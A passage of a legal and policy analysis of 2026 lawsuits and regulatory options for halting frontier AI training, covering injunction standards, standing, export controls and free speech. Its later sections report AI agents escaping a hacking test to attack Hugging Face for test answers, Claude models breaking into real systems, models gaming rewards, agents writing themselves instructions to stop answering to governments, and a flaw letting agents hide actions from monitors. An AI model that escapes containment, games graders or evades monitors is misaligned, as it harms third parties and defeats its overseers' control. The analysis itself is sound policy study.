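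OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). It also said it would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The company denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which prompted a separate criminal investigation by Uthmeier's office (Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times.

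Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and helps users plan violence, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety (Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)). They also want damages, penalties and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)).

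The nonprofits are not seeking money. They and their co-plaintiffs argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the five companies know of no reliable way to control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

### Borrowed law and public nuisance

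California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other laws. For instance, if a company breaks a labelling rule that only an agency can enforce directly, a customer who lost money as a result can usually sue under the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction and recover money the company wrongly took, but not damages.

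Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice can also be "unfair" without breaking another law. California courts disagree about the test. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a breach of public policy found in a particular constitutional provision, statute or regulation. The nonprofits might cite SB 53, California's frontier AI law, as proof of a state policy against catastrophic risk. The companies would reply that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and leaves its penalties to the attorney general. They might add that the Unfair Competition Law cannot forbid what the legislature has permitted. But that defence usually needs clear permission, and SB 53's requirement that companies report on a risk is different from permission to create it.

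The nonprofits' main claim under a law not written for AI is public nuisance. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Classic examples are a factory that fouls the air and an obstruction that closes a road. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits say frontier models endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their computer systems.

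Courts are divided over whether making a product can be a public nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld most of a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. Tom's Hardware reports that New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta in August 2026. In both cases the state won money to repair harm that had already happened. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, however, threw out an opioid judgment in 2021 and refused to extend nuisance law to making and selling lawful products.

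Florida also has a precedent that weighs against such an order. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County wanted a judge to make gun companies redesign their weapons. An appeals court refused, saying that the county was trying to regulate firearms through the judiciary. OpenAI can make much the same argument against a request for a court to supervise its training.

But a gun maker gives up control of a gun when it sells it, whereas OpenAI runs its models on servers it controls. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July came from the company's own test, with no customer involved. Nuisance law therefore suits loss of control better than it suits the virus example, in which a student commits the crime. OpenAI is already blaming a third party's crime in its defence against the private suits over the university shooting. It argues that a chatbot is not a product and that its maker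 is not liable for criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November, the company asked a federal court to dismiss amended versions of those suits (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

### How a judge decides before trial

A court grants a final injunction only after the plaintiff has won. Because a trial can take years, a plaintiff may ask for a preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, to prevent harm in the meantime. In Florida, the plaintiff normally has to show that they are substantially likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, that other remedies, such as damages, would be inadequate, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts apply a similar test. In *Winter v. Natural Resources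 Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court said that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible.

California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how the harm of waiting compares with the harm of an injunction. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other. Courts in many states also make the test easier for a government that sues under a statute authorising injunctions, often by presuming that a violation harms the public. This helps the nine states only against conduct that their statutes forbid.

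Judge Richard Posner put the comparison into a formula in a 1986 case about hospital supplies. A court should grant the order if P × H_p is greater than (1 − P) × H_d. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H_p is the irreparable harm the plaintiff would suffer before trial without the order, and H_d is the irreparable harm the order would do to the defendant.

Suppose a trial is a year away and a halt would cost the developer $20 billion, none of which it could recover. Suppose also that training new models during that year carries the risk from the earlier negligence example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion epidemic, or $1 billion of expected harm. If the plaintiffs have a 30 per cent chance of winning, their side of the formula comes to $300 million and the developer's to $14 billion, so the judge should refuse the order. If the chance of the epidemic were 1 in 100, the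 plaintiffs' side would rise to $30 billion and the judge should grant it. The two sides are equal when the chance is roughly 1 in 200.

Few state judges use the formula explicitly, but it shows that the result depends on which probability the judge accepts. It also favors the plaintiffs by assuming that the halt removes the risk, but Florida and the eight states have sued only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep training.

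OpenAI's pause makes a temporary order harder to justify, because an emergency injunction isn't needed against something that has already stopped. Courts are wary of this argument because a company could stop when sued and start again when the case ends. OpenAI has said it will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but Florida wants someone else to make that decision.

Cost is another problem for the nonprofits. California normally requires a private plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction to guarantee payment of the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Four charities could not guarantee $20 billion. A judge can excuse a plaintiff who cannot afford the guarantee, but might hesitate when the possible losses are that large. States usually do not have to provide a guarantee.

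### Two precedents on risk alone

The best precedent for the plaintiffs is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services*, a 1981 Illinois Supreme Court case. A company was burying toxic chemical waste above an abandoned coal mine, with permits from the state's environmental agency. The village feared that the ground would sink, the containers would leak and the chemicals would reach its water or explode. None of this had happened. After a trial of more than a hundred days, the judge ordered the company to close the site and remove the waste, and the state Supreme Court upheld the order. It held that a court can act before any harm occurs if a dangerous result is highly probable.

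Justice Howard Ryan, who agreed with the result, thought that the required probability of harm should fall as its possible severity grows. His approach would suit the AI plaintiffs much better, because they can more easily prove that the harm would be enormous than that it is highly probable. But he wrote only for himself, and the opinion does not bind judges in Florida or California.

In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The trial court dismissed the suit despite the size of the feared harm. In 2010 a federal appeals court agreed, holding that speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone the right to sue.

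The AI suits fall between these cases. The scientists running the collider had studied the fear and rejected it, while some AI executives say the danger is real. But the Wilsonville experts could explain each step, from the sinking ground to the leaking containers, and a judge could check their reasoning against the geology. Nobody can yet explain in that much detail how a particular training run would lead to a catastrophe. The plaintiffs can come closest with cyberattacks, since agents have already escaped a test environment and broken into another company.

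### Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofits' complaint uses the companies' own words to show that the risk is more than speculative. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity, and Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

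Altman has called for slower development, so Uthmeier describes his motion as a rare request for an injunction that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed", according to Engadget. But an executive can want every developer to slow down without accepting an order that stops only his own company, a distinction OpenAI made in its reply to the motion.

Courts generally admit a party's own statements against it. That makes the warnings usable, but their weight varies:

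- Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not announce its founding until December that year, so he was not speaking for the company. Florida can use the statement against Altman himself, because he is a defendant there.
- Amodei's 25 per cent covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do. It does not estimate the chance that Anthropic's next model will cause a disaster before trial.
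- Florida also cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He was no longer at OpenAI when he wrote that, so Florida would probably need him to testify.

Incident reports are better evidence than forecasts because they describe what particular models did. Uthmeier's motion refers to reports of tens of thousands of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. A judge would still want to know how many were serious. The nonprofits' examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

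If a court relies on executives' forecasts of disaster to grant an injunction, they will stop making such forecasts in public. Legislators and voters would then know less about what developers expect, although the companies would still have to warn their investors.

### Standing and imminence

Unlike the states, the nonprofits must show that they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports them. The California Supreme Court held that an association could sue because its staff had spent time countering an insurance policy that threatened its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit does not count.

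The companies will probably respond that campaigning about AI is part of what these groups do anyway. That objection is strongest against the Alliance for Secure AI and weaker against Public Citizen, which also works on drug safety and trade. Only one plaintiff needs standing for the case to continue. The nonprofits also have good reason to stay in state court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for standing from doctors' groups that had spent money opposing an abortion drug.

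Even if the plaintiffs have standing, the court must still decide whether the harm is imminent. They can argue that it has already begun, and repeated unauthorised intrusions are good evidence that more will follow. But courts try to fit an order to the harm the plaintiffs have shown. A judge could accept that another hacking incident is likely and order OpenAI to secure its tests, without accepting that extinction is likely enough to justify stopping all training.

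### Writing an order that a company can obey

An injunction has to specify what the defendant may not do, in enough detail that a judge can later decide whether the defendant disobeyed. All three requests have trouble meeting this requirement. Florida's would cover "any" AI model, which might include a small spam filter. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the motion's phrase "third-party approved safety guardrails", which is narrower than approval of the model itself. A judge would have to decide whether the third party must approve the guardrails or the model, who the third party is, and what it should test for.

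The eight states' order looks narrower, but engineers already use AI to write code for new models, so the judge would have to decide how little human work can remain before a model counts as improving itself. The exception for models aligned with human values is even harder to apply. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, and the states themselves allege that OpenAI cannot control its current models. If OpenAI has to "ensure" alignment, the order might work as a complete ban.

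A freeze on "new models" avoids the question of values, but the court would have to define "new." Developers often update existing models, and a large update can add more ability than a release under a new name. An order limited to "more capable" models would need a measure of capability. Tests can measure skill in coding or virology, but a model can improve at one and get worse at the other.

The plaintiffs could use a threshold from existing law, such as the 10^26 training operations in SB 53. A developer can check that number before training, and a judge can check it afterwards. The threshold would exclude some dangerous models trained with less computing power and include some harmless ones, but it would still be enforceable.

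Judges can also appoint experts. When the US government settled its antitrust case against Microsoft, the court's final judgment created a committee of three software specialists to monitor compliance from inside the company. A similar committee could inspect OpenAI's training safeguards. But the Microsoft committee had detailed terms to apply because the parties had negotiated them.

### Legislatures, Washington and state borders

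A court with the power to halt development may still decide to leave the matter to legislators or regulators. California courts can decline Unfair Competition Law cases that would require them to settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's work, as an appeals court did in 2001 in a dispute over how insurers paid for health care. AI companies can also point out that California rejected a stricter bill in favour of SB 53. In Florida, OpenAI can cite Uthmeier's September call for new legislation to punish companies whose chatbots take part in crime, though he can seek criminal penalties without conceding that civil law is inadequate.

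Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, answered for the plaintiffs that "we are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation (Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). Public nuisance law has always let courts act against dangers that no statute names. This supports hearing the case more than it supports granting the broadest order, because a judge can act against a particular danger and let lawmakers decide how fast the industry should move.

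The Constitution lets federal law override state law, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds because there is no federal statute on frontier models. President Trump's December 2025 order told federal officials to resist state regulation of AI, and ABC Color's *Jueza nombrada por Trump revisará demanda de Florida contra ChatGPT* (2026) discusses Florida's suit in that context. A president cannot cancel state consumer law by executive order, but a statute from the next Congress could, depending on how it treats older state laws.

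OpenAI has already tried to have Florida's suit heard in federal court. It moved the case there on 2 July, arguing that one count relied on federal children's privacy rules. The state replied that it was suing only under Florida law and had mentioned the federal rules as one of several ways to show an unfair practice (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, after a delay of about ten weeks (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

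The companies could also argue that the suits interfere with national policy towards China. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California insurance law because it conflicted with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. A general wish to stay ahead of China is weaker grounds for blocking a suit than a signed agreement, but a judge might give it weight when considering the public interest, especially if the Justice Department asked.

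State borders may be a bigger obstacle for Florida and the eight other states. OpenAI's main office is in San Francisco, and the Constitution limits a state's power to control business that takes place entirely elsewhere. Florida can decide whether OpenAI offers ChatGPT to children in Tampa, but it has a much weaker claim to decide whether engineers in California may train a model that nobody in Florida can use. Uthmeier could answer that an escaped model can attack a Florida hospital from anywhere, but he would again have to show that such an attack is likely. The nonprofits largely avoid this problem because they sued in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters.

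### Chatbot injuries and catastrophe in one complaint

The state suits combine two different kinds of harm. One of the eight complaints lists "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Kobach's complaint makes claims about young users and also describes agents that hacked other companies and wrote themselves instructions to stop answering to governments.

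Combining these claims has practical advantages. The families' injuries are concrete, so the court will probably let at least part of each case continue, and the state can then demand records. Both Florida and the Raine family also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing, cutting it to one week. If that is true, the company's testing habits matter for models with dangerous biology capabilities as well as for chatbots used by lonely teenagers.

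The disadvantage is that the harm a plaintiff proves may not justify the order it requests. If OpenAI misled parents, a judge can make it correct its advertising and check users' ages. Stopping the next model would do little for those parents, particularly since later models might be safer for children. Florida has another problem because it filed its complaint in June, before the Hugging Face attack. Judges generally grant temporary orders only to protect the rights a plaintiff has sued over, so OpenAI can argue that the September motion concerns a different dispute. Florida could fix this by amending its complaint.

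Five of Florida's six requests concern children, data or marketing. A judge who wanted to grant some relief without supervising AI research could approve several of those and refuse the first request on the list. The nonprofits have no such fallback because they seek only to stop development and deployment. But if their case survives, a court will have to consider catastrophic risk directly.

### Which outcomes are plausible

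Most of the requests to limit development will probably fail, either through early dismissal or because a judge refuses to issue the order. The nonprofits could lose their whole suit, because a California judge could accept that they have standing and still decline to set policy for an industry. The states' suits will likely continue on their consumer claims even if the judges reject the limits on development.

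The states have a good chance of getting OpenAI's internal documents. The Musk v. Altman trial in May made public the diary of OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", and Florida's case now relies on both, according to Tom's Hardware. A coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June, and the company responded by describing its protections for children, Fortune (2026) reports. After the July attack, Alabama subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Iowa and 14 other states warned OpenAI that failing to keep records could lead to sanctions if litigation followed (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*).

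Disclosure in a lawsuit is a limited safety measure. Judges often keep trade secrets confidential, state lawyers are not trained in virology, and the documents describe models that already exist. But a test result showing that OpenAI knew of a serious danger would be hard to keep secret for long, and it might persuade a judge who found Altman's remarks too vague.

A settlement that requires testing is also plausible. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded more rigorous testing from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Their concern was chatbots that flatter or delude vulnerable users, so a settlement might cover only that. OpenAI has a financial reason to negotiate because it plans to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney,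 explains that the company must tell investors about important government proceedings. An injunction that changed OpenAI's training procedures would also affect the product it is selling.

State officials have obtained broader terms from OpenAI before. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, who supervises charities registered there, agreed not to object if OpenAI met conditions that included a safety committee with power to halt a model's release. That committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit, but the nine states could ask for an outside tester, and for tests that cover hacking and biology as well as conversations with teenagers. A judge could enforce such an agreement if the parties made it a court order.

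A court is least likely to halt all new frontier development, but a narrower order is conceivable. In August a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office. The demand was limited to a particular activity that had already hurt someone, and complying would burden OpenAI far less than a general halt. A judge could grant something similar in response to Florida's motion, since courts can order less than a plaintiff asks for. Such an order would place a real limit on one developer's internal use, but OpenAI would almost certainly appeal, and a higher court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

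## Whether any lever limits training and internal use

A rule that applies at release does not limit a developer that is still training a model or using it inside the company. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest evidence so far that a model can do harm before anyone outside its developer can use it. OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the hacking.

### The attack on Hugging Face

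OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could break into software. The test had 898 hard tasks, and OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, went online and talked to one another without permission. Some then attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system.

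Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page analysis that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published on the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and some refused to take part. Many of the others already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring system also checked how they had found it.

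OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found Hugging Face had already done so.

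OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A review before release would probably have missed this danger. OpenAI would have had no reason to submit a model it did not plan to release, and officials who examined its products would have seen a safer setup. When the company later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also did not run the software that monitors a model's reasoning during the July tests. The company says this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

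Testing itself was the dangerous activity. Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale, when an outside evaluator left a test environment connected to the internet and Claude models broke into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A law that required more testing without containment rules could therefore increase the risk of losing control of a model, even while reducing the risk of customer misuse.

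### The companies' own pauses

So far, only developers' own decisions have limited training in the United States. The table lists the interruptions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Why | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview | The model was gaming its rewards | Training resumed from an earlier copy |
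| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, for about a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | Staff rebuilt the system and re-certified repaired tasks |
| July to August | OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or go online, then two weeks of training on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
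| July to August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, briefly its own, and higher-risk training tasks for several weeks | The three incidents | New monitoring; some tasks were still on hold on 31 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Repairs, after teams of agents had tried to break out |

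Neither company mentioned an official order or a legal duty as a reason for any of these steps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the company's own standards and its Preparedness Framework, which sets danger thresholds for its models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold even after the two-week pause, and restarted a large run on 28 August, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

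States had demanded in August that OpenAI stop its riskiest tests, but the dates of the September pause suggest that growing legal pressure had little effect on when training resumed. The pause began eight days before Florida's attorney general asked a judge to halt new models. It ended three days after he filed and one day after the FTC confirmed its investigation. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it had restarted both training and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI published that statement about three weeks after the restart.

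California's SB 53 might have played some part, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for hacking, which under its framework calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). That requirement, backed by SB 53, is the nearest thing to a legal limit on training in the United States, though OpenAI can rewrite the framework. In August it said it planned to revise it to make it stricter.

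The pauses did some good. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during the April freeze the company found problems in more than 10 per cent of its training tasks, including some that a model could pass only by cheating. To test the effect of such flaws, it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that the way a company trains a model can matter as much as the computing power it uses, and a regulator would need constant access to the company's systems to check its training methods.

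Still, each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Safety work also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the activity it monitors, and a rival can use less by monitoring its models less closely. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Voluntary pauses are therefore least likely when competitors are closest to each other.

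### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could observe a training run in progress, which no government tester has a clear legal right to do.

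A pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in 2026 gives some idea of what such access could achieve. According to The Straits Times, the reviewers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when training resumed. OpenAI also limited their separate study of the July attack to the events of 7 to 13 July, although the first warning signs dated from May.

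An evaluator who depends on the company for access can report a danger but cannot stop a training run. The company's promise would have more force as a term of a settlement with the FTC or a state.

### Chip export controls

Export law limits training more directly, though only abroad. Sending China the most advanced AI chips, the machines that make them or some of the materials used to make them requires an American licence. The Commerce Department wrote these rules expressly to limit China's ability to develop AI and supercomputers, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An "Entity List" adds licence requirements for named companies, including Chinese chip designers with military links. Americans also need a licence to help China make certain chips, even if they send nothing across the border.

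Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips running together for weeks, so a developer that cannot get them cannot train a model of that size, whatever its views on safety. Unlike the order against Fable, the control does not require anyone to find a dangerous ability first or decide whether answering a prompt is an export.

It is hard to say how far the controls have slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for the model that made it famous in early 2025, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first controls, issued in October 2022, and Commerce banned its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. That is good evidence that the controls hurt, because he had little reason to flatter American policy. But Chinese models kept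 improving, and in Anthropic's own comparison Kimi K2.7 found the same minor flaws as Fable. Better defences against distillation may also have delayed one Chinese developer's flagship model, which makes it harder to tell what the chip rules achieved alone.

Smuggling and licensed sales both weaken the export controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption against such sales with a case-by-case review. Chinese developers could also rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, a route that Commerce narrowed only in November 2026.

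Whether slower Chinese development makes a catastrophe less likely depends on who would have caused it. China's leading developers often publish their weights, and nobody can recall them afterward. If such a model could guide an amateur through making a virus, delaying it by a year would also delay that danger by a year. Governments could use the time to stockpile vaccines and tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

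Loss of control is different, because the worst known incident happened at an American company with as many chips as it could buy. Export controls did nothing to slow that company, and they might have freed up chips for it, since chips Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to American developers. Supporters reply that a larger lead gives American companies time to be careful. This is plausible, since OpenAI could hardly have paused for two weeks if a rival had been two weeks behind. But a lead reduces risk only if its holder uses some of it for safety, and officials who fear coming second, such as Jay Clayton, are more likely to want to extend it.

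### Building a domestic limit from existing powers

The Commerce Department cannot use export law to ration chips between two American companies training models in Texas. The obvious alternative is the Defense Production Act, which concerns domestic industry. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the president could use it to reserve chips for companies that meet safety conditions and, in theory, to order a company that doesn't meet them to prioritize other work over frontier models. In a crisis, he could also give government users priority for rented computing power, which would leave less for training.

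Mark and Scher (2025) make the case against such schemes in *Governing AI R&D*. They accept that a generous reading of the Act might let officials make cloud companies favour vetted customers or turn away unvetted ones, and that advanced chips could count as scarce materials. But Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence, and they doubt that a court would let the president use it to restrict supply for safety reasons. The information power, which Biden used for his reporting thresholds, could let officials find out about a large training run but not stop it.

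Until 2024, judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what the statute means. Together with the major questions doctrine, this leaves agencies little room to limit training. *Governing AI R&D* finds no agency with authority over the general capabilities of AI. Aviation and drug regulators can control how their own industries use it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's testing centre, can write standards but cannot enforce them.

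Their conclusion that existing powers allow neither approval of models nor secrecy for research carries extra weight because they would like both. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to stop developing superintelligence. But nine months after they wrote, Commerce took Fable off the market, which shows that officials can restrict access to a model without a clear legal basis if the company does not sue. The order did not stop Anthropic from training models.

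An agreement between companies is more realistic. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act shields approved voluntary agreements from antitrust suits. Developers could use it to agree on common safety tests, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that they could also use it to pause, or to agree on a pace for increasing the size of training runs. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" of this sort. Section 708 could make one lawful without a new statute, but it would not provide a way to verify compliance. An agreement would also need the approval of a president who wants to keep America in the lead, and any developer could refuse to join.

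### Free speech and the control of models

A limit that survived a challenge to the government's authority would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. Mark and Scher look first at *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court treated his source code as speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but did not do the same for object code, which only machines read. The ruling does not bind other courts.

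They apply the distinction to each part of an AI system:

- Engineers write, read and discuss training algorithms, so these are probably speech, with the strongest protection in universities.
- Weights are trillions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument, so they resemble object code and are probably not speech.
- A model's answers are probably protected as the speech of the person who asked for them, and people have a right to receive information as well.
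- Hardware falls outside the First Amendment altogether.

A cap on chips or computing power would therefore meet the weakest free-speech objection. Its difficulty is finding a statute that authorises it.

Rules on release are harder to defend. Requiring permission before speaking is a "prior restraint", which courts treat with great suspicion. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for models to survive if it has the safeguards the Supreme Court has required of other licensing schemes: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The June order against Anthropic would do badly against these requirements, since Lutnick's letter gave no reasons and set no standard for lifting the restriction. Anthropic could have raised this point in court alongside its arguments about exports, though it would first have had to persuade a judge that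 selling access to a model is speech.

The outcome would also depend on what the rule targeted. If officials tested a model for power-seeking behaviour, a court might treat the rule as regulating conduct and ask only whether it served an important government interest. A ban on answers about making a virus targets particular content, so the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful dispute resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher consider pathogens a closer match to that case than loss of control, which some judges might find too abstract. The Hugging Face attack has since made loss of control less abstract, though a judge would still have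 to infer a risk of mass death from a theft of data.

### The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy model

Controlling research would go further than controlling chips, because a better training method lets a developer do more with the computing power it has. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946. It created a category called restricted data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of their nuclear material. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they are an academic with no government funding.

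The Act covers AI only in narrow cases. If a model worked out an unpublished detail of a bomb's design, that detail might be restricted data, because the definition depends on the subject of the information and not on who produced it. But the Act would not apply to a method for training better models or to instructions for making a virus. Mark and Scher therefore treat the Act as a template for a new law and say that no existing power allows the government to classify AI research in the same way.

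Even under a new law, secrecy would face the strictest free-speech test. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, several justices looked for proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. In 1979 one judge found that standard met for nuclear secrets and ordered *The Progressive*, a magazine, not to print an article that claimed to explain the hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published much of the same information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the order.

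In 1979 the government could point to the destruction of Hiroshima. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused nothing comparable, and the July attack was far less destructive. Secrecy would also be harder to keep for AI. In the 1950s, a foreign state that learned how to build a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who learns a better training method may need only commercially available chips. Researchers outside government have published most of the field's basic methods, and no law can make those secret again.

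A new law would also have to let its regulator act quickly. According to *Governing AI R&D*, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule, the public usually gets up to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take 240 days, not counting drafting. Congress can exempt an agency from them, and Mark and Scher urge it to do so. Without an exemption, an agency that had sent a finished proposal to the White House on the day OpenAI admitted its role in the attack might not have had a rule in force until March 2027.

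## Whether indirect routes reach catastrophic risk

In October 2025, two state attorneys general got OpenAI to agree in writing that a safety committee could stop its releases. They could do this without a new rule or a lawsuit because they supervise charities and a charity controls OpenAI. The federal government also has indirect influence when it buys AI systems and funds biology research. Nobody designed these powers for frontier models, but they may reduce risks that the more direct powers do not cover.

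### The charity that controls OpenAI

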